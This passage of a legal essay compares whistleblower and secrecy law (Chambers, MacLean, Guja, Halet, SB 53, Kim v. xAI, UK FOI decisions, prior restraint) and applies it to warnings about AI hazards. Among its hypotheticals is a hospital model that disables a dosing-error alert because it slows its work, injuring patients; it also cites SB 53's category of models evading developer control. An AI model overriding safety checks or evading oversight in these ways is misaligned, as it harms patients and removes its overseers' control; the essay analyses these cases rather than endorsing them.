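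The court did not, however, protect another remark from the same interview. The newspaper reported Chambers as saying that she had "asked for $8 million more for next year", and the department accused her of revealing budget deliberations before the president had sent the budget to Congress. Her lawyers conceded that the figure disclosed no danger on its own, but argued that it was part of her larger warning about how the lack of money was affecting public safety. The court disagreed. If an engineer emails a regulator about a dangerous model and mentions the company's confidential revenue forecast in the next paragraph, the forecast could be unprotected for the same reason.

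The department had based its charge about her public remarks on one set of quotations. Since the Act protected one of them, the whole charge failed. The court sent the case back for the board to decide whether the department would have dismissed her anyway.

### What the board made of her other statements

The Merit Systems Protection Board ended the dispute in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011). It sorted the remaining statements to the reporter and the congressional aide by the same three factors.

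| What Chambers said | Protected? | The board's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dealers were taking over smaller parks again after officers moved to the monuments | Yes | The harm had already occurred and had a stated cause |
| There were "not enough of us" to protect the green spaces | Yes | It summarised the specific claim about drug dealing |
| Officers had to ignore drunk drivers, because an arrest would take two of them off the road | Yes | The danger was already present and had a stated cause |
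| Officers guarding monuments worked 12-hour shifts with few bathroom breaks | No | She gave no example of harm to the public |
| Her "greatest fear" was a death in a park or a missed threat at a monument | No | It was vague, and nothing specific supported it |
| The shortage would "almost surely" cost lives or destroy a national symbol | No | It was too speculative |

The statements that lost protection were the most serious ones. An attack on a Washington monument was plausible two years after September 11, but Chambers had given the board no way to judge her prediction. The board accepted that such a prediction might well be reasonable below some staffing level, but nothing in her statements indicated that she thought the force had fallen that low. She might have done better to state that level and the current one. Her general remark about green spaces was no more precise than her fear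 of a death, but it kept its protection because she had backed it with an example.

The department could still have won by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed Chambers even if she had made no protected disclosures, but it failed to do so. The board found the department's evidence on the budget charge weak, partly because the same reporter had written four days later that the $8 million "was needed", which matched Chambers's account of what she had said. In January 2011, more than seven years after the interview, the board cancelled her suspension and dismissal. It declined to review the order restricting her interviews because, under earlier rulings, the order was not the sort of personnel action it could reverse.

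### MacLean and the air marshals

The Department of the Interior had complained that Chambers told the public how thinly her officers were spread, which a criminal might find useful. The judges gave this complaint little attention. In another case, which reached the Supreme Court, the government's main worry was that someone might misuse the disclosed information.

The US Supreme Court set out the facts in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Robert MacLean was an air marshal, assigned to passenger flights to stop hijackings. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed all its marshals about an al-Qaeda plan to hijack aircraft, possibly before the end of the summer. A few days later, MacLean received a text message saying that the agency had cancelled all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. He thought this was dangerous and also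 illegal, since federal law required marshals on high-risk flights. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels, and an agent in the inspector general's office said nothing could be done.

MacLean then told a reporter at MSNBC. After the story appeared, several members of Congress criticised the cancellations, and within 24 hours the agency put the marshals back on the flights. The agency identified MacLean as the source only after he criticised the marshals' dress code on television, in disguise, and colleagues recognised his voice. In 2006 it fired him for disclosing sensitive security information. The Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group that supported MacLean in court, says in *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Fired Air Marshal* that the agency labelled the text message sensitive only after it was sent.

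The Act does not cover disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law", and the agency's own regulations banned employees from revealing where marshals were deployed. All nine justices agreed that such regulations were not "law" in this sense. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that an agency could otherwise escape the Act by writing a rule against whistleblowing. The government also relied on the statute that authorized the regulations, and the court split seven to two on that argument. Roberts, for the majority, held that the statute itself prohibited nothing and only gave the agency power to create prohibitions.

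The government warned that protecting people like MacLean would "gravely endanger public safety", because the secrecy of security information would then depend on the judgement of each of the TSA's 60,000 employees. Roberts called such concerns legitimate but said Congress or the president had to address them. Liptak (2015) explained in *Justices Rule Dismissal of Air Marshal Unlawful* that Congress could amend the law, or the president could prohibit disclosure by executive order.

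Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy. She argued that Congress, by requiring the agency to ban disclosures that would damage transport security, had shown that it meant to prohibit them. SCOTUSblog's *Justices adopt broad view of whistleblower protections in air marshal dispute* (2015) quotes her as refusing to give way to "sheer formalism" when there was little dispute that revealing marshals' locations could be dangerous.

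Her objection has some force. The majority never asked how much the leak might have helped a hijacker, or whether the benefit was worth that risk. The Supreme Court also did not decide whether MacLean's concern was justified, because the lower court had sent that question back to the board. The three factors would probably have favored him, since the government itself had told him that an attack might come within weeks and how the hijackers planned to carry it out.

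The agency's reversal shows that managers were unwilling to defend the cancellations once the public knew about them. It provides little evidence about whether anyone would have hijacked a flight from Las Vegas, so it does not prove that MacLean was right. To avoid hindsight bias, a judge would ask what MacLean knew when he called the reporter.

The reversal matters more for judging the misuse risk. Once the marshals were back on the flights, anything a hijacker had learned from the story was out of date, so the leak exposed passengers for about a day. AI hazards vary greatly in how long they can be exploited. A company that runs a model on its own servers may be able to block a dangerous use within hours. The detector would stay vulnerable for ten weeks, and nobody can recall the copies of a model once its developer has released it for public download.

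MacLean could also have revealed less. The government accepted that the statute did not require the agency to stop an employee from revealing that marshals would be absent from important flights, as long as the employee didn't say which ones. That warning might still have gotten Congress involved. It resembles a warning to detector owners that names the brand but not the method.

### Weighing the damage in Guja and Halet

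The European Court of Human Rights does the weighing that the American majority avoided. It hears claims that a state has failed to protect freedom of expression, including that of employees whom the national courts have let down. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008) it set out six criteria for deciding whether a state should have protected a whistleblower:

- whether the employee had another effective way to report the problem
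- how much public interest the information had
- whether the information was authentic
- how much damage the disclosure did
- whether the employee acted in good faith
- how severe the punishment was

Moldova's prosecution service dismissed Iacob Guja, the head of its press department, for giving a newspaper two letters suggesting that politicians and officials were pressuring prosecutors. The court accepted that the letters could damage public confidence in the service, but found that the public had a stronger interest in learning about improper pressure than in preserving that confidence. By the same reasoning, an AI company or its regulator could not win a case merely by showing that a true warning had made people trust it less.

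In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights broadened the harm that judges should weigh from the employer's losses to all the harm a disclosure does, including harm to third parties and the public. A Luxembourg court had fined Raphaël Halet €1,000 for giving a journalist tax documents belonging to corporate clients of his employer, the accountancy firm PwC. The European court also held that the public interest in a disclosure is usually strongest when it reveals unlawful acts, weaker when it reveals lawful but reprehensible conduct, and weakest when it only feeds a public debate. Halet won even though his documents fell into the weakest category, since the tax arrangements were legal.

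American judges in the Chambers case asked mainly what kind of danger each statement revealed, while European judges would also consider the harm the statement did. A detailed account of how to silence the detector reveals a real danger, so it might easily satisfy the three factors. Under the European criteria, a judge could find that the engineer was right to warn the safety agency but wrong to post the working attack online, because posting it added a great deal of harm and hardly any public benefit. The European approach seems better for AI hazards, since many of them carry some risk of misuse.

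The drawback is that an employee cannot easily predict the result. Halet lost in Luxembourg and then before a smaller panel of the European court in 2021. He won, by twelve votes to five, only when the Grand Chamber reheard the case. European judges disagreed this much about the disclosure of tax returns, so an engineer can hardly be sure how they would weigh a disclosure about a model's hacking skills.

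### California's law for AI employees

Few laws specifically protect AI whistleblowers. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A frontier developer may not gag or punish a covered employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes is a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", as long as the danger comes from the developer's own work and stems from a catastrophic risk.

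The quoted phrase is almost the same as the federal one, with the two adjectives reversed. Federal rulings on the older phrase do not bind California's courts, but they are an obvious place for judges to look. The need for a catastrophic risk adds another hurdle. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident the model must be doing at least one of three things:

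- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from the federal government's lawful activities. A fall in share value does not count as damage to property, so an employee could not rely on the prospect of a stock market crash alone.

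This part of SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester on the safety team would normally qualify, but a colleague in sales who saw the same results probably would not. The protection applies only to disclosures made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. An AI employee who went to reporters, as Chambers and MacLean both did, could not rely on it.

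Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and must publish anonymized yearly summaries. An employee can therefore make a protected disclosure that the people at risk never hear about.

In other ways the law favors employees. The burden of proof is much the same as in the Chambers case: once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. An employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider how the company's conduct might deter colleagues from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order, so the employee could avoid a seven-year wait like Chambers's.

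The detector example shows how narrow the definition of catastrophic risk is, because the engineer could easily be right about the danger and still lack this protection. The engineer has excellent evidence of a danger to three million homes. But if a human attacker directs the model, the model is not acting without meaningful human oversight, and the second item on the list may not apply. Even if it does apply, and one attack silences every detector for the full ten weeks, more than 50 people would still have to die or be seriously injured to meet the definition. That is roughly one person for every 60,000 homes, and the engineer doesn't know how common serious leaks are.

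California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, might still protect the engineer. It covers employees outside the safety team, and SB 53 leaves it intact. But section 1102.5 protects reports of what an employee reasonably believes is a violation of law, so the engineer would have to work out which law someone was breaking.

### Two warnings about AI

Suppose two employees of an AI company each write to a federal regulator. The first reports that forty hospitals have used the company's model to process drug orders since March. After an update, the model began switching off an alert for tenfold dosing errors at six of them because the alert slowed its work. Two patients received the wrong dose and became seriously ill.

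The second employee, who studies biological risks, writes that in perhaps three years a successor to the model will be able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, that the company's safeguards will fail, and that millions of people could die.

| | Drug orders | Future model |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The harm has already happened | It depends on several predictions all coming true |
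| Timing | Now | Perhaps three years away |
| Nature of the harm | Serious injury, perhaps death | Millions of deaths |

The first warning would almost certainly count as a substantial and specific danger under the standards applied to Chambers because, like her statement about road accidents, it describes an injury and a likely cause. The second resembles her prediction that short staffing would almost surely lead to deaths. The harm it describes is far more substantial but much less specific, and the federal Act requires a danger to be both substantial and specific.

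That can be a poor way to rank dangers. If the second employee is right that there is a 1% chance of a million deaths, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths, far more than the first hazard is likely to cause. But the three factors are not an expected-value calculation, so even extreme severity does not make up for a lack of specificity. The rule has a sensible purpose, because almost any employee can describe a remote catastrophe, and a judge has no good way to tell a 1% chance from one in a million. But it works badly for irreversible hazards.

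California's SB 53 makes the problem harder because most hazards that people have already observed were too small to meet its threshold, and most that are large enough are still predictions. The drug warning has evidence behind it, but the harm it describes falls far short of 50 casualties. The virus warning concerns the kind of catastrophe the law defines, but it may not describe a specific danger.

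The second employee can improve the warning by replacing predictions with facts about the present. Two earlier federal cases that Judge Dyk cited show how. A designer of body armour complained that real mines were much more powerful than the ones the armour had to withstand, and the board protected the complaint because soldiers relying on the armour would be in grave danger. An employee of an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to a *proposed* transfer of safety management to people without the right training. The court let the claim proceed because the employee had explained in detail why inexperience would be dangerous.

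A better version of the virus warning might say that in last week's tests the current model guided untrained people through seven of ten key steps, up from three for the previous model, and that the company plans to release the next model in four months with the same safeguards. This is still a forecast, but the regulator can check the scores, the trend and the release date. If the tests show no such trend, the employee has some reason to doubt the concern.

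Sometimes the employee has no test results because the company has not run the tests. SB 53 offers a second route in these cases because it also protects covered employees who report violations of its transparency rules. Those rules require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and they forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the company promised in its framework to test for biological risk and then skipped the test, the employee can report the broken promise without showing that anybody is in danger. The usefulness of this route depends largely on how specific the framework's promises are, and each company writes its own framework.

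A concern can be justified even if the law does not protect its disclosure. The judge in a dismissal case has to rule yes or no on protection, but a regulator can respond in proportion to the evidence. One ambiguous result might justify asking for a second test, and a run of bad results might justify delaying a release. The three factors can also help the regulator choose a response, as long as the regulator does not mistake a lack of observed harm for evidence of safety.

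### Kim v. xAI

On 9 June 2026 an engineer named Devin Kim sued xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and its owner, SpaceX, in a California state court. Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, wrote the *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), and everything in it is an allegation. Kim now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

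Kim joined xAI in April 2024. He alleges that from December 2024 he complained repeatedly that the company gave safety too little attention. In January 2025 he warned that Grok might give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons, and in July he proposed strengthening its tests and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. He also studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently, concluded that it did, and in August sent a written report to the legal department. He alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, called AI safety "useless" and said "AI will kill us all anyway".

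Kim says he briefed Elon Musk on the work on 12 September 2025 and planned to demonstrate it the following week. On 15 September Ba told him that the project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim says the company's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, objected that there was no basis for this and later told him that Ba had kept changing the reason.

The governor signed SB 53 two weeks after the dismissal, and Kim does not rely on it. His main claim is under section 1102.5, so his lawyers must connect his warnings to violations of law. They link the weapons warning to a federal ban on giving weapons instructions to people who intend violence, and the bias warning partly to a California policy against discrimination in AI. They also argue that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased.

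Kim's own account gives stronger evidence for his warning about racial bias than for his more catastrophic warning about biological weapons. He had studied how Grok treated racial groups and written up the results. His lawyers describe his worries about biological weapons and the tests he wanted, but no test in which Grok gave someone usable instructions. SB 53 might not have helped him much even if it had been in force. Racial bias on its own is not a catastrophic risk under that law. Kim also joined the safety team full-time only in July 2025, so xAI could have argued that he was not a covered employee when he made his earlier complaints.

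His lawyers also argue that events proved him right. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This fits a warning about bias fairly well, although the lawyers blame it on clumsy instructions that xAI had added to correct a supposed bias. They also cite the sexual images of real people, including children, that Grok later generated without consent. The closest warning they describe is a complaint, after xAI released an image generator, that safety had too few resources. That complaint is too general to count as a prediction of those images.

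Neither company had commented when the Financial Express reported on the suit, and there seems to have been no public ruling or settlement by early December 2026. If the case goes to trial, the jury will have to decide whether Kim had reasonable cause to believe that xAI was breaking the law and whether Ba dismissed him because of his complaints, but not whether Grok could help someone make anthrax.

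## Testing fear of panic as a reason for secrecy

A company can usually keep a hazard secret by saying nothing. It has to defend its silence to an outsider only when someone has a right to see its records, when a lawsuit forces it to hand them to an opponent, or when a journalist already has them. Officials are more likely to have to defend theirs, because in many countries anyone may ask to see the records they hold. A company or official who cites fear of panic must then persuade a judge or regulator, who can ask for evidence.

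Judges and regulators in Britain and the United States have often let authorities keep hazards secret, usually because somebody might misuse the details and sometimes to protect particular people whom disclosure would hurt. They have rarely done so because the public might panic.

### What a British authority has to show

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone can ask a British public authority for information it holds. If the authority refuses, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, who heads the regulator for such requests (the ICO). The losing side can appeal the Commissioner's decision to a tribunal.

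Section 38 is the exemption that best fits a fear of panic. According to the ICO's *Section 38*, it applies where disclosure "would, or would be likely to" endanger anyone's physical or mental health, or anyone's safety. Authorities will usually rely on the health part if they are worried about alarm and the safety part if they are worried about attackers.

According to the ICO's *The prejudice test* (2013), the authority must prove that disclosure would cause, or would be likely to cause, more than trivial harm to the interest that the exemption protects. Embarrassment therefore does not count under section 38. The authority must also state which level of likelihood applies. "Would" means a chance of more than 50%, while "would be likely" can mean less than that but requires a real and significant risk.

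Arguments for secrecy that rely on forecasts of public behaviour often fail because the authority cannot show that disclosure would cause the harm. Hammersmith and Fulham council in London refused to publish its detailed rules for towing illegally parked cars. It believed that drivers who knew the rules would park wherever they risked only a fine, but it had no evidence of this. The tribunal thought publication might even reduce illegal parking, since some drivers would learn that they were more likely to be towed than they had assumed. Officials who predict panic may likewise misjudge how much alarm disclosure would cause, and disclosure might even reduce alarm.

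Even when an exemption applies, the authority must usually carry out the public interest test. Under the ICO's *The public interest test*, it can withhold the information only if the reasons for secrecy outweigh the reasons for release, so it must release the information if they are equal. The reasons for secrecy must relate to the exemption, but the reasons for release can be as general as the value of open government. Drawing on a 2020 appeal ruling, the solicitor Ibrahim Hasan explains in *The public interest test under EIR and FOI* that the weaker the case on one side, the less it takes on the other to outweigh it, and that whoever decides must consider what people would learn from the document.

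Officials who fear panic often add that the public would misunderstand the information. Under the ICO's guidance, this argument usually carries little weight, because the authority can publish an explanation with the information. In one case the Food Standards Agency withheld information about the safe time and temperature for cooking burgers. The agency accepted that it could attach an explanation, but thought some newspapers would ignore the explanation and print sensational headlines about the company concerned. The Commissioner replied that an authority can always offset that risk with a statement.

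"Always" is too strong, because a minority of women stopped taking the pill after the 1995 warning even though it came with advice to continue. The ICO's current guidance is more careful, allowing the argument where an explanation is impossible or would not limit the damage, and where the authority already plans to publish the information with the necessary context.

Existing alarm can be a reason for disclosure, because the guidance recognises a public interest in releasing information that would show people their worries are unfounded. In July 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that an authority relying on several exemptions may add together the public interest reasons behind each. A weak claim about alarm could therefore support a stronger claim about crime, but only if the alarm itself meets the terms of an exemption.

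### Hillingdon's flood report

Ruislip Lido is a recreational lake in the London Borough of Hillingdon. The council was considering changing how it managed the water level and had commissioned a scoping note to identify the work a flood risk assessment would need. Peter Silverman asked to see the note. The council refused, and more than a year passed before the Commissioner ordered its release, according to Get West London.

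The request fell under the Environmental Information Regulations, a parallel set of rules with a presumption in favour of disclosure. Hillingdon relied on an exception for unfinished material and said it would publish a final report once the Environment Agency had seen it. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO orders council to publish flood risk report* quotes the council's argument that the note on its own could cause "unwarranted confusion and panic", especially among people a flood might affect. The council also expected more enquiries than it could handle properly.

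The Commissioner did not give significant weight to fears of "undue anxiety, panic and resource intensive activity", and did not believe the enquiries would overwhelm the council. He thought the note had value before the full assessment arrived, because it concerned plans for major works in the area. Under the ICO's decision, *London Borough of Hillingdon* (2011), the exception applied but the public interest favoured disclosure, and the council had 35 days to comply.

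The people the council expected to panic were also the ones who could most use the information. Officials with a hazard to disclose will often face this problem, since the people at risk have the most reason both to be frightened and to want to know. Hillingdon seems to have offered only a prediction that they would panic. The Commissioner could accept that some people would worry and still give that worry little weight.

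The ruling has limits as a precedent. Tribunals need not follow the Commissioner, who is a regulator. The note also described a natural hazard near a lake, and nobody suggested that publishing it would help anyone cause a flood.

### The list of unsafe tower blocks

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people after flames spread through the building's cladding. In February 2018 someone asked the housing ministry for the names and locations of other high-rise blocks whose cladding did not comply with official guidance. The ministry made one argument about alarm and another about misuse, and the ICO's *Decision notice* (2019) deals with them separately.

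The ministry said residents should hear the news from their building's owner, and that reading it on a published list would cause alarm and anxiety. The Commissioner rejected this. Landlords had already told the residents, so the list would give them no new information. Newspapers had also identified some of the blocks and quoted residents by name, and the ministry offered no evidence that this coverage had harmed anyone's health. The Commissioner also relied on an earlier tribunal ruling that distress is not the same as mental ill-health, so showing that people will be upset is not enough to qualify for the exemption.

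The argument about misuse succeeded, and the list stayed secret. The ministry feared that arsonists or terrorists would use it to choose a target. The Commissioner did not think an attack was more likely than not, but she accepted that one "may very well occur", which met the lower threshold. She cited 3,172 deliberate fires in homes in the year to June 2018, reports of arson in tower blocks, and the official terrorism threat level, then "severe". A complete national list would give an attacker much more than the handful of names already in the press, and residents already knew about their own buildings.

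This evidence of danger was not strong. The Commissioner conceded that the fire statistics did not relate directly to the buildings on the list, and none of them showed that arsonists choose targets from published documents. She had asked for proof that earlier publicity had damaged someone's health, but not for proof that it had attracted an arsonist. This difference may be justified, because a fire in such a building could kill dozens of people, but it gives officials an incentive to describe a worry about alarm as a worry about attackers.

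Claims that information could be misused don't always succeed either. The ICO's *Department for Housing, Communities and Local Government* (2024) summarises a case in which someone asked for the target dates for safety work on a single building. The Commissioner accepted that the exemption for danger to safety applied, but ordered the department to release the dates. A target completion date is probably less useful to an arsonist than a national list, and it lets residents see whether the work is late.

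### Two decisions that went the other way

The medicines regulator, the MHRA, invited people to register before their covid vaccination and report how they felt afterwards. More than 2,500 pregnant women took part. In April 2023 Cheryl Grainger asked how many of them had miscarried, given birth early or suffered serious side effects. The MHRA refused because it planned to publish the results in a peer-reviewed journal.

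The First-tier Tribunal's *Cheryl Grainger v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2025) sets out the MHRA's reasons. The monitoring method was new to the agency, some data were missing, and many of the questions invited only a yes or no. The agency thought short answers that did not discuss these limits could cause "unnecessary concern" in a vulnerable group and might lead some women to refuse vaccination. The Commissioner agreed that planned publication would reduce this risk. The Tribunal dismissed Grainger's appeal in March 2025. Solicitors Journal's *Tribunal dismisses appeal over vaccine data disclosure* reports that the Tribunal stressed the value of expert review and noted that the MHRA had already published interim reports.

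Grainger had a fair point about those interim figures, which showed that 565 of 1,366 pregnant women (41%) had reported an adverse reaction. She wanted the full data to learn how serious the reactions were. The public already had an alarming figure without the detail that might have put it in proportion. The MHRA replied that its wider assessment, which also drew on other studies, had raised no particular safety concerns.

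The fear of alarm helped justify a delay in this case, but not permanent secrecy. The delay also grew. The MHRA first expected to publish the article in late 2023 or 2024, and later said it would submit it, rather than publish it, by the end of August 2024. The longer delay does not by itself make the original refusal wrong, because the balance of interests is legally judged as of the time when the authority should have answered. A government body that has tested an AI model and plans a report could use the same exemption, but after a two-year delay, people might have stopped using the model by the time the report came out.

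The other decision involved the UK Health Security Agency, which held a vaccination register that included dates of death. In June 2024, the Commissioner let the agency withhold some details about people who had died, on the ground that releasing them would endanger someone's health (ICO, *UK Health Security Agency*, 2024). A second ICO decision under the same title (2024) reached the same result in August. The tribunal dismissed appeals against both.

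Clare Craig, a doctor, was among those who lost a case over this data. She had asked for each person's age group, vaccination dates and date of death, without names. According to Craig (2025), in *The UK Refuses to Releases Vaccine Death Data*, the agency argued that opponents of vaccination would present the data out of context and so discourage people from being vaccinated. The tribunal did not accept this, saying that "we would have needed specific evidence". But it did accept that preparing the data would cost too much, and that someone could identify individuals in the data and contact their relatives, which was likely to cause at least a few relatives serious psychological harm.

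This account comes from Craig, who was on the losing side. She complains that the evidence about identifying people was heard in a closed session that her lawyers could not attend, and that the claim of psychological harm rested on a witness's assertion. If that is right, the tribunal demanded stronger evidence about the public's reaction than about the relatives'. The claim about the relatives is easier to support, though, because a bereaved mother who gets a call from a stranger about her son's vaccination is an identifiable person with a foreseeable injury. The claim that the public would lose confidence is a forecast about millions of people, and the agency needed something like the research on the 1995 pill warning to support it.

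### A request for the detector file

Suppose a British safety agency holds the engineer's report on the carbon monoxide detector, and a journalist asks for it. The agency probably could not justify withholding it by arguing that three million households would be anxious, because distress is not ill-health and the agency could publish an explanation with the report.

A better argument is that some households may take the detector down without buying a replacement. That danger is physical, so it fits section 38 without any claim about feelings. The agency would need evidence, such as results from testing the message, and would have to show that a plain instruction to leave the detector in place would not solve the problem.

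The agency could withhold the method of attack, but whether to withhold the brand name is a harder question. The name would help an attacker, much as the list of tower blocks would help an arsonist. But the tower blocks' residents already knew about their cladding, whereas the detector's owners do not know about the hazard. A regulator who followed the reasoning in the cladding case could therefore reach the opposite result here and release the brand name while withholding the method.

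### American flood maps

Exemption 7(F) of the American Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger anyone's life or physical safety. It does not mention mental health or distress. It also has no public interest test, so a judge who accepts the danger does not weigh it against what the public would learn.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the leading case on dams in 2014, *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. U.S. Section, International Boundary and Water Commission*. A campaign group had asked for emergency plans for two dams on the Rio Grande and maps of the areas that would flood if a dam failed. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the court, held that the commission could withhold the maps because terrorists or other criminals could use them to choose which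 dam to attack and to predict the damage.

The Hillingdon and Rio Grande cases both involved documents about floods, and the two authorities got opposite results largely because they gave different reasons for secrecy. Hillingdon said that residents would panic, while the American commission said that someone might blow up a dam. The commission feared attackers, as the government did in the case of the air marshal Robert MacLean.

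The ruling keeps from families a map that would show whether their houses are in the flood zone, because the same map would show an attacker how many people would drown. 7(F) gives judges no way to weigh the harm to those families. Officials can reduce that harm by telling each household about its own address, but the exemption doesn't require them to.

The government once tried to extend 7(F) to cover people's reactions. It withheld photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners in Iraq and Afghanistan, arguing that the pictures would provoke violence against troops and civilians. The danger it predicted was revenge rather than panic. In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York rejected the argument in *ACLU v. Department of Defense*, holding that the government could not rely on a danger to an unspecified member of so large a group. Congress then passed a law allowing the defence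 secretary to withhold the photographs, and the Supreme Court set the ruling aside. The D.C. Circuit has since read the exemption's reference to "any individual" more broadly.

### Sealed court files

Freedom of information laws cover public bodies, so they apply to an AI company's internal tests only if a public body has a copy. Lawsuits can reach much further, because in American civil cases each side must give the other its relevant internal documents before trial. A judge can order the recipients to keep those documents confidential. If Devin Kim's case against xAI gets to that stage, the two sides might exchange documents about Grok's safety tests under such an order.

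The Zyprexa litigation shows how an argument about alarm can arise at this stage. Patients sued Eli Lilly, which makes the antipsychotic drug, over weight gain and diabetes, and Lilly handed over internal documents under a confidentiality order. In December 2006 an expert witness for the patients passed some of them to James Gottstein, an Alaska lawyer who had demanded them in an unrelated case. Gottstein distributed copies, and the New York Times published a series of articles about them.

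Lilly asked Judge Jack Weinstein in New York to get the documents back, arguing among other things that patients who read them out of context might be frightened into stopping their treatment. In February 2007 Weinstein ordered Gottstein and several others to return the documents and stop spreading them. He accepted that selective disclosure could confuse patients and unfairly damage Lilly's reputation. But his order rested mainly on the finding that Gottstein and the expert had deliberately evaded the confidentiality order, so he did not have to decide how many patients would stop taking the drug.

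Lilly had some reason to worry, since people who abruptly stop an antipsychotic can relapse badly. But patients also had an interest in knowing what the manufacturer knew about diabetes. In September 2008, after the litigation had progressed, Weinstein unsealed many of the documents because the public interest in them by then outweighed Lilly's interest in confidentiality.

Florida takes most of this choice away from judges. Its Sunshine in Litigation Act, passed in 1990, forbids a court to make any order that conceals a public hazard or information people could use to protect themselves from one, and it has no exception for public alarm. An agreement to hide a hazard is void, so a company cannot buy a victim's silence about it in a settlement.

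Florida's definition of a public hazard is poorly suited to AI. It covers a device, product, procedure or similar thing that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". The hospital model that switched off dosing alerts would probably qualify, because two patients became seriously ill. The carbon monoxide detector would not, because the engineer knows of no injuries, and neither would a model that might one day help someone make a virus. The law also seems to make no allowance for the misuse of disclosed information. After a fatal attack, a judge could find it difficult to seal even the part of a document that explains how to repeat it.

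### Orders against publication

The most drastic way to keep a hazard secret is a court order forbidding its publication, which American lawyers call a prior restraint. In June 1971 the government sought such orders to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American involvement in Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three, holding in a short unsigned opinion that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. In a separate opinion that lawyers often quote, Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

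Erwin Griswold, who argued the case for the government, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. He had the benefit of hindsight, but his statement suggests that the officials who briefed him had overstated the danger.

Eight years later the government won, though only temporarily. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in *United States v. Progressive*. He accepted that the article might help a medium-sized country build such a bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let just anyone build one at home. Wrongly silencing the magazine would harm its right to publish, but wrongly letting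 it publish, he wrote, might result in nuclear annihilation. The government dropped the case that September, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the article appeared soon afterwards.

Neither case was about frightening the public. If the government could not stop publication by predicting harm to a war, it would have little hope of doing so by predicting anxiety. *Progressive* is closer to AI because Morland had combined harmless-looking parts into something dangerous, as an AI model can. The ruling would probably be hard to use against a newspaper that reported only that a model can silence a detector. The government would have a stronger case against an article that included working instructions, but Warren also relied on a statute that specifically restricts nuclear weapons data, and Congress does not appear to have passed anything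 comparable for AI.

### The false cry of fire

People who think a warning is irresponsible often compare it to shouting fire in a crowded theatre. The comparison, originally without the word "crowded", comes from *Schenck v. United States* (1919), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official who had sent leaflets against conscription to men called up for the First World War. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that free speech would not protect a man "falsely shouting fire in a theatre and causing a panic".

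Holmes wrote about falsely shouting fire in a theatre. He did not object to shouting fire in a burning one, which is a warning. False alarms can kill. In 1913, somebody falsely shouted fire at a Christmas party for striking miners' families in Calumet, Michigan. Because people believed the shout and the building had few ways out, 73 of them died in the crush on the stairs.

The theatre example did not fit Schenck's case well, because his leaflets argued that conscription was wrong rather than reporting an emergency. Holmes used it to argue more generally that the circumstances of speech matter, and that Congress could punish words that created a "clear and present danger" of an evil it had the power to prevent.

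Little of this is still law. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) the Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. The Court has never formally overruled the result in *Schenck*, but Schenck's leaflets would almost certainly be legal today. The theatre example has a firmer legal basis than the case it came from, because states can still punish people who knowingly raise false alarms that cause harm. An engineer who warns of an AI hazard on good evidence, and turns out to be mistaken, has not knowingly raised a false alarm.

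### The designation of Anthropic

Judges have had one notable opportunity to test an official claim of danger involving an AI company, although the case did not concern the disclosure of a hazard. It arose from a contract under which Anthropic supplied the US Department of War with Claude Gov, a version of its Claude model, on the condition that nobody use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended the limits, arguing in part that the model was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

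President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to label the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington.

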